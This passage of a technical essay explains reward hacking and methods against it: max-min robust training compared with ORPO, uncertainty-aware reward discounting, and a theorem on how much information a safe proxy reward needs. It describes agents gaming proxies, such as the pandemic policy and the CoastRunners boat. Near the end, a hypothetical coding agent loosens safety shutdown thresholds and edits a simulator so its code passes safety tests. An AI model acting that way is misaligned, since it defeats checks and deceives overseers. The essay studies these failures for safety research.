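This objective resembles ORPO's, but it subtracts the squared gain in proxy reward from the $\chi^2$ term. The penalty therefore covers only the part of the agent's departure from the reference policy that the gain in proxy reward doesn't explain. The worst-case reward has a formula, so the agent needs one training run for each value of $r$ and no separate search for that reward.

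Suppose Alice already has a controller for a robot that patrols a park. It spends half its time on dirt, a quarter on grass and a quarter on sand, and it never meets lava. After rescaling, her proxy gives sand 1.41, dirt 0 and grass −1.41. If the correlation is 0.5, only two sets of values for these three terrains are possible:

| Reward | Dirt | Grass | Sand | Average, all sand | Average, half sand and half dirt |
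|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's proxy | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Candidate that favours dirt | 0.87 | −1.57 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.35 |
| Candidate that favours sand | −0.87 | 0.16 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.35 |

A literal agent stays on the sand. If Alice really favours dirt, this agent does slightly worse than the old controller, which averages 0 under both candidates. The max–min agent gives up grass and splits its time between sand and dirt, earning 0.35 under either candidate.

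Lava never appears in the controller's occupancy, so the correlation doesn't restrict its value, and the worst-case reward can make it arbitrarily bad. The max–min agent therefore avoids lava, much as a cautious IRD agent does. For the same reason, it would also avoid good things that are missing from the occupancy, such as a pot of gold.

The max–min agent uses a reference policy in place of IRD's training environment, which loses much of the evidence about the designer. If Alice's controller had always kept off the grass, the agent would have as little information about grass as about lava, even if she had spent weeks adjusting the grass weight. It doesn't use the proxies she tried and rejected. It also has one correlation for the whole reward, so it can't treat a weight she tested as more reliable than one she left at its default. A reference policy based on the robot's behaviour in her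 tests would recover some of this evidence, but Liu and colleagues' reference policies mostly imitate existing controllers or recorded behaviour.

### How well the robust policies did

They tested the method on five tasks. Four have proxies with flaws that are easy to describe: the traffic proxy rewards speed instead of short commutes, the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, the insulin proxy uses the patient's expected costs instead of health risk, and the tomato-watering proxy pays a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth, the agent is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Its proxy reward comes from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model is used as the intended reward.

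The table gives average results, rescaled so that the reference policy scores 0. "Worst" is the score under the least favourable correlated reward, excluding states and actions the reference policy never visits.

| Task | Intended reward, ORPO | Intended reward, max–min | Worst, ORPO | Worst, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
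| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

In the pandemic task, ORPO raised the proxy reward and lowered the intended one, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Max–min training improved on the reference policy in all five tasks, but ORPO earned more intended reward than max–min training in three of them, including the language-model task.

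Each comparison favours one side. ORPO's results use the penalty weight that gave the highest intended reward. A real designer couldn't choose the weight that way, because she would need the intended reward, which she is unable to write. The worst-case columns favour max–min training because it optimises the worst case directly.

Both methods estimate $L$ by training a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. The original ORPO code undertrained this classifier, and its loss on the traffic task stayed near 1.4, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues trained it longer and brought the loss below 0.2. This improved ORPO's worst case in all four tasks they tried, but its intended reward fell from 16.9 to 10.3 on the traffic task and from 6.3 to 4.0 on the tomato task. Max–min training earned more intended reward than the retrained ORPO on both.

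If the intended reward is one of the correlated rewards, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, then the new policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference by at least the value of the objective. The values in the last column are all negative, so this guarantee does not rule out that the policies are worse than the reference, although all of them were in fact better. An exact solution could never score below 0, since the agent could copy the reference policy, so either the training stopped well short of the best policy or the estimates of $L$ are still poor.

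The choice of $r$ matters even more. In the tomato task, the reference policy earned 5.96 before rescaling. Max–min training earned between 6.7 and 8.2 with $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6, but no more than about 1.0 with $r$ at 0.1 or from 0.7 to 0.9. In traffic, it beat the reference policy at only two of the eight values from 0.1 to 0.8, which were 0.3 and 0.4. A designer who chooses $r$ badly can end up with the reward hacking she was trying to prevent. Liu and colleagues choose the value with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the intended reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing $r$.

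They also tried restricting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, which is closer to IRD's hypothesis space. This version earned 3.7 in the pandemic task, more than any other method. Its guaranteed improvement was positive in both tasks where they used it, as long as the intended reward used only the proxy's features. When they allowed the intended reward's own features, the guarantee was negative. In the pandemic task, the worst reward then put about three quarters of its total weight on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy.

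A designer can use the worst-case weights to find the features on which a trained policy does badly, and so see which parts of her proxy need attention. For now she has to revise the proxy by hand, because the method takes the proxy, the reference policy and $r$ as fixed.

Each run took between 1 and 37 hours, up to five times as long as the original ORPO. This is much longer than a gridworld planner takes, but far less time than 10,000 training runs would take.

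### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

Measuring disagreement is another substitute for computing a posterior, and it takes less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several neural networks to predict the total reward that will follow each action, and collects several people's ratings of it. The agent gives the reward less weight where the networks or the raters disagree.

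Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents in comparisons with nine other methods. That figure is a best case. The raters were three simulated annotators, so it is also weak evidence about disagreement among people. The method assumes that the proxy's error is small wherever the networks and the raters agree.

That assumption fails in the cases that motivate IRD. The CoastRunners boat kept circling the same three targets, so networks trained on its experience would probably have agreed, correctly, on how many points the lagoon was worth. Their agreement would not have shown that points were the wrong thing to maximize. Likewise, if three raters all forget that lava is dangerous, they will agree that it is harmless.

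This uncertainty depends on what the agent has experienced, whereas IRD's depends on which situations the designer considered. If Alice's robot drives over lava a thousand times, its networks will learn to predict the proxy reward there very well, and the discount will shrink. An IRD agent would stay as unsure as before, because driving over lava gives it no new information about what Alice wants. Singha's method has no record of the situations Alice considered, so it can't tell whether lava was one of them.

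Liu and colleagues tried a simpler way of using several models in their language-model task. They fine-tuned the same small pre-trained model five times with different random seeds and averaged the scores of the resulting reward models. Before rescaling, the reference policy scored 15.97. Training with the averaged models raised this to 16.12, and max–min training with a single model raised it to 16.32. Averaging ignores the disagreement between models that Singha's method relies on, so this doesn't test the method directly. But all five models learned from the same preferences, so any mistake in those preferences would have affected all of them.

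### How much information a safe reward needs

Developers who cannot compute the posterior could instead try to write a proxy good enough for an agent to take literally. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which this would require an impractical amount of information.

Its model describes a very capable agent that knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat r$. Each policy leads to an outcome, which can be an entire future history, and the intended reward $r^*$ gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r)$ measures how many bits the proxy contains about the intended reward, and a designer must send at least that many to specify the proxy.

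The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the best policy that can be chosen without knowing the environment or the intended reward. It is like a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is a capable agent with an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world into something nobody values. Its average result is $\bar V$, with a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma$. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its average intended reward is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

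The main theorem states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The second factor is the difference, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one that does so with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. It is large when the threshold is far above what an arbitrary reward would achieve.

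To illustrate the formula, suppose every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0, and only one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group possible. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so for the agent to be safe half the time, her proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in half of them. This takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

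That is about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the text of a short book. For a realistic coding agent, the paper suggests terabytes for each outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. Terabytes would describe an outcome completely, but picking out some safe outcome takes only enough bits to narrow the possibilities down to the safe ones. That number grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. If one outcome in $10^{30}$ were safe instead of one in a hundred, the total in the simple case would rise about twentyfold, to 6 megabytes. The terabyte estimate holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that nearly every detail of the description has to be right.

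The theorem also has strong conditions. The intended reward must be independent of what the environment makes possible, and the values of different outcomes must be independent of one another. Under the second condition, an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about any other. Alice's rewards don't meet this condition, because a single weight determines how much lava counts against every path that crosses it. With the right features, she can specify a good reward with a handful of numbers. But someone still has to supply those features, and they may contain part of the information that the theorem counts.

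A further theorem allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into groups that share the same value, while different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, but uses the attainability of a group instead of a single outcome. The paper argues that this hardly helps, but it assumes that outcomes in the same group are possible in exactly the same environments. If a group is broad, such as every future in which the power grid keeps working, a capable agent can probably reach some member of it in almost any environment. The first factor then falls to about 1, and the required information may be small.

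Where the conditions do hold, IRD can't avoid them. An IRD agent that plans with its average reward also pursues a fixed reward, calculated from the proxy. The calculation can make better use of the proxy's information, but it can't add information about what Alice wants. The theorem's model also leaves out the maps on which she tested her reward.

Another option is to limit the agent by penalizing it for departing from the best uninformed policies, much as ORPO penalizes departures from a reference policy. The paper proves that, however few bits the designer can send, some combination of proxy and penalty strength does better than those policies, provided that some of them are sometimes better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find the proxy or the strength, and Liu and colleagues' results with different values of $r$ suggest that finding the right strength can be difficult.

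The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. In the paper's example, a coding agent for an electricity company is rewarded for few outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. A designer could forbid either trick once she discovered it, but she couldn't list every trick beforehand. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that asks her before changing the thresholds, and the paper leaves open when asking would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
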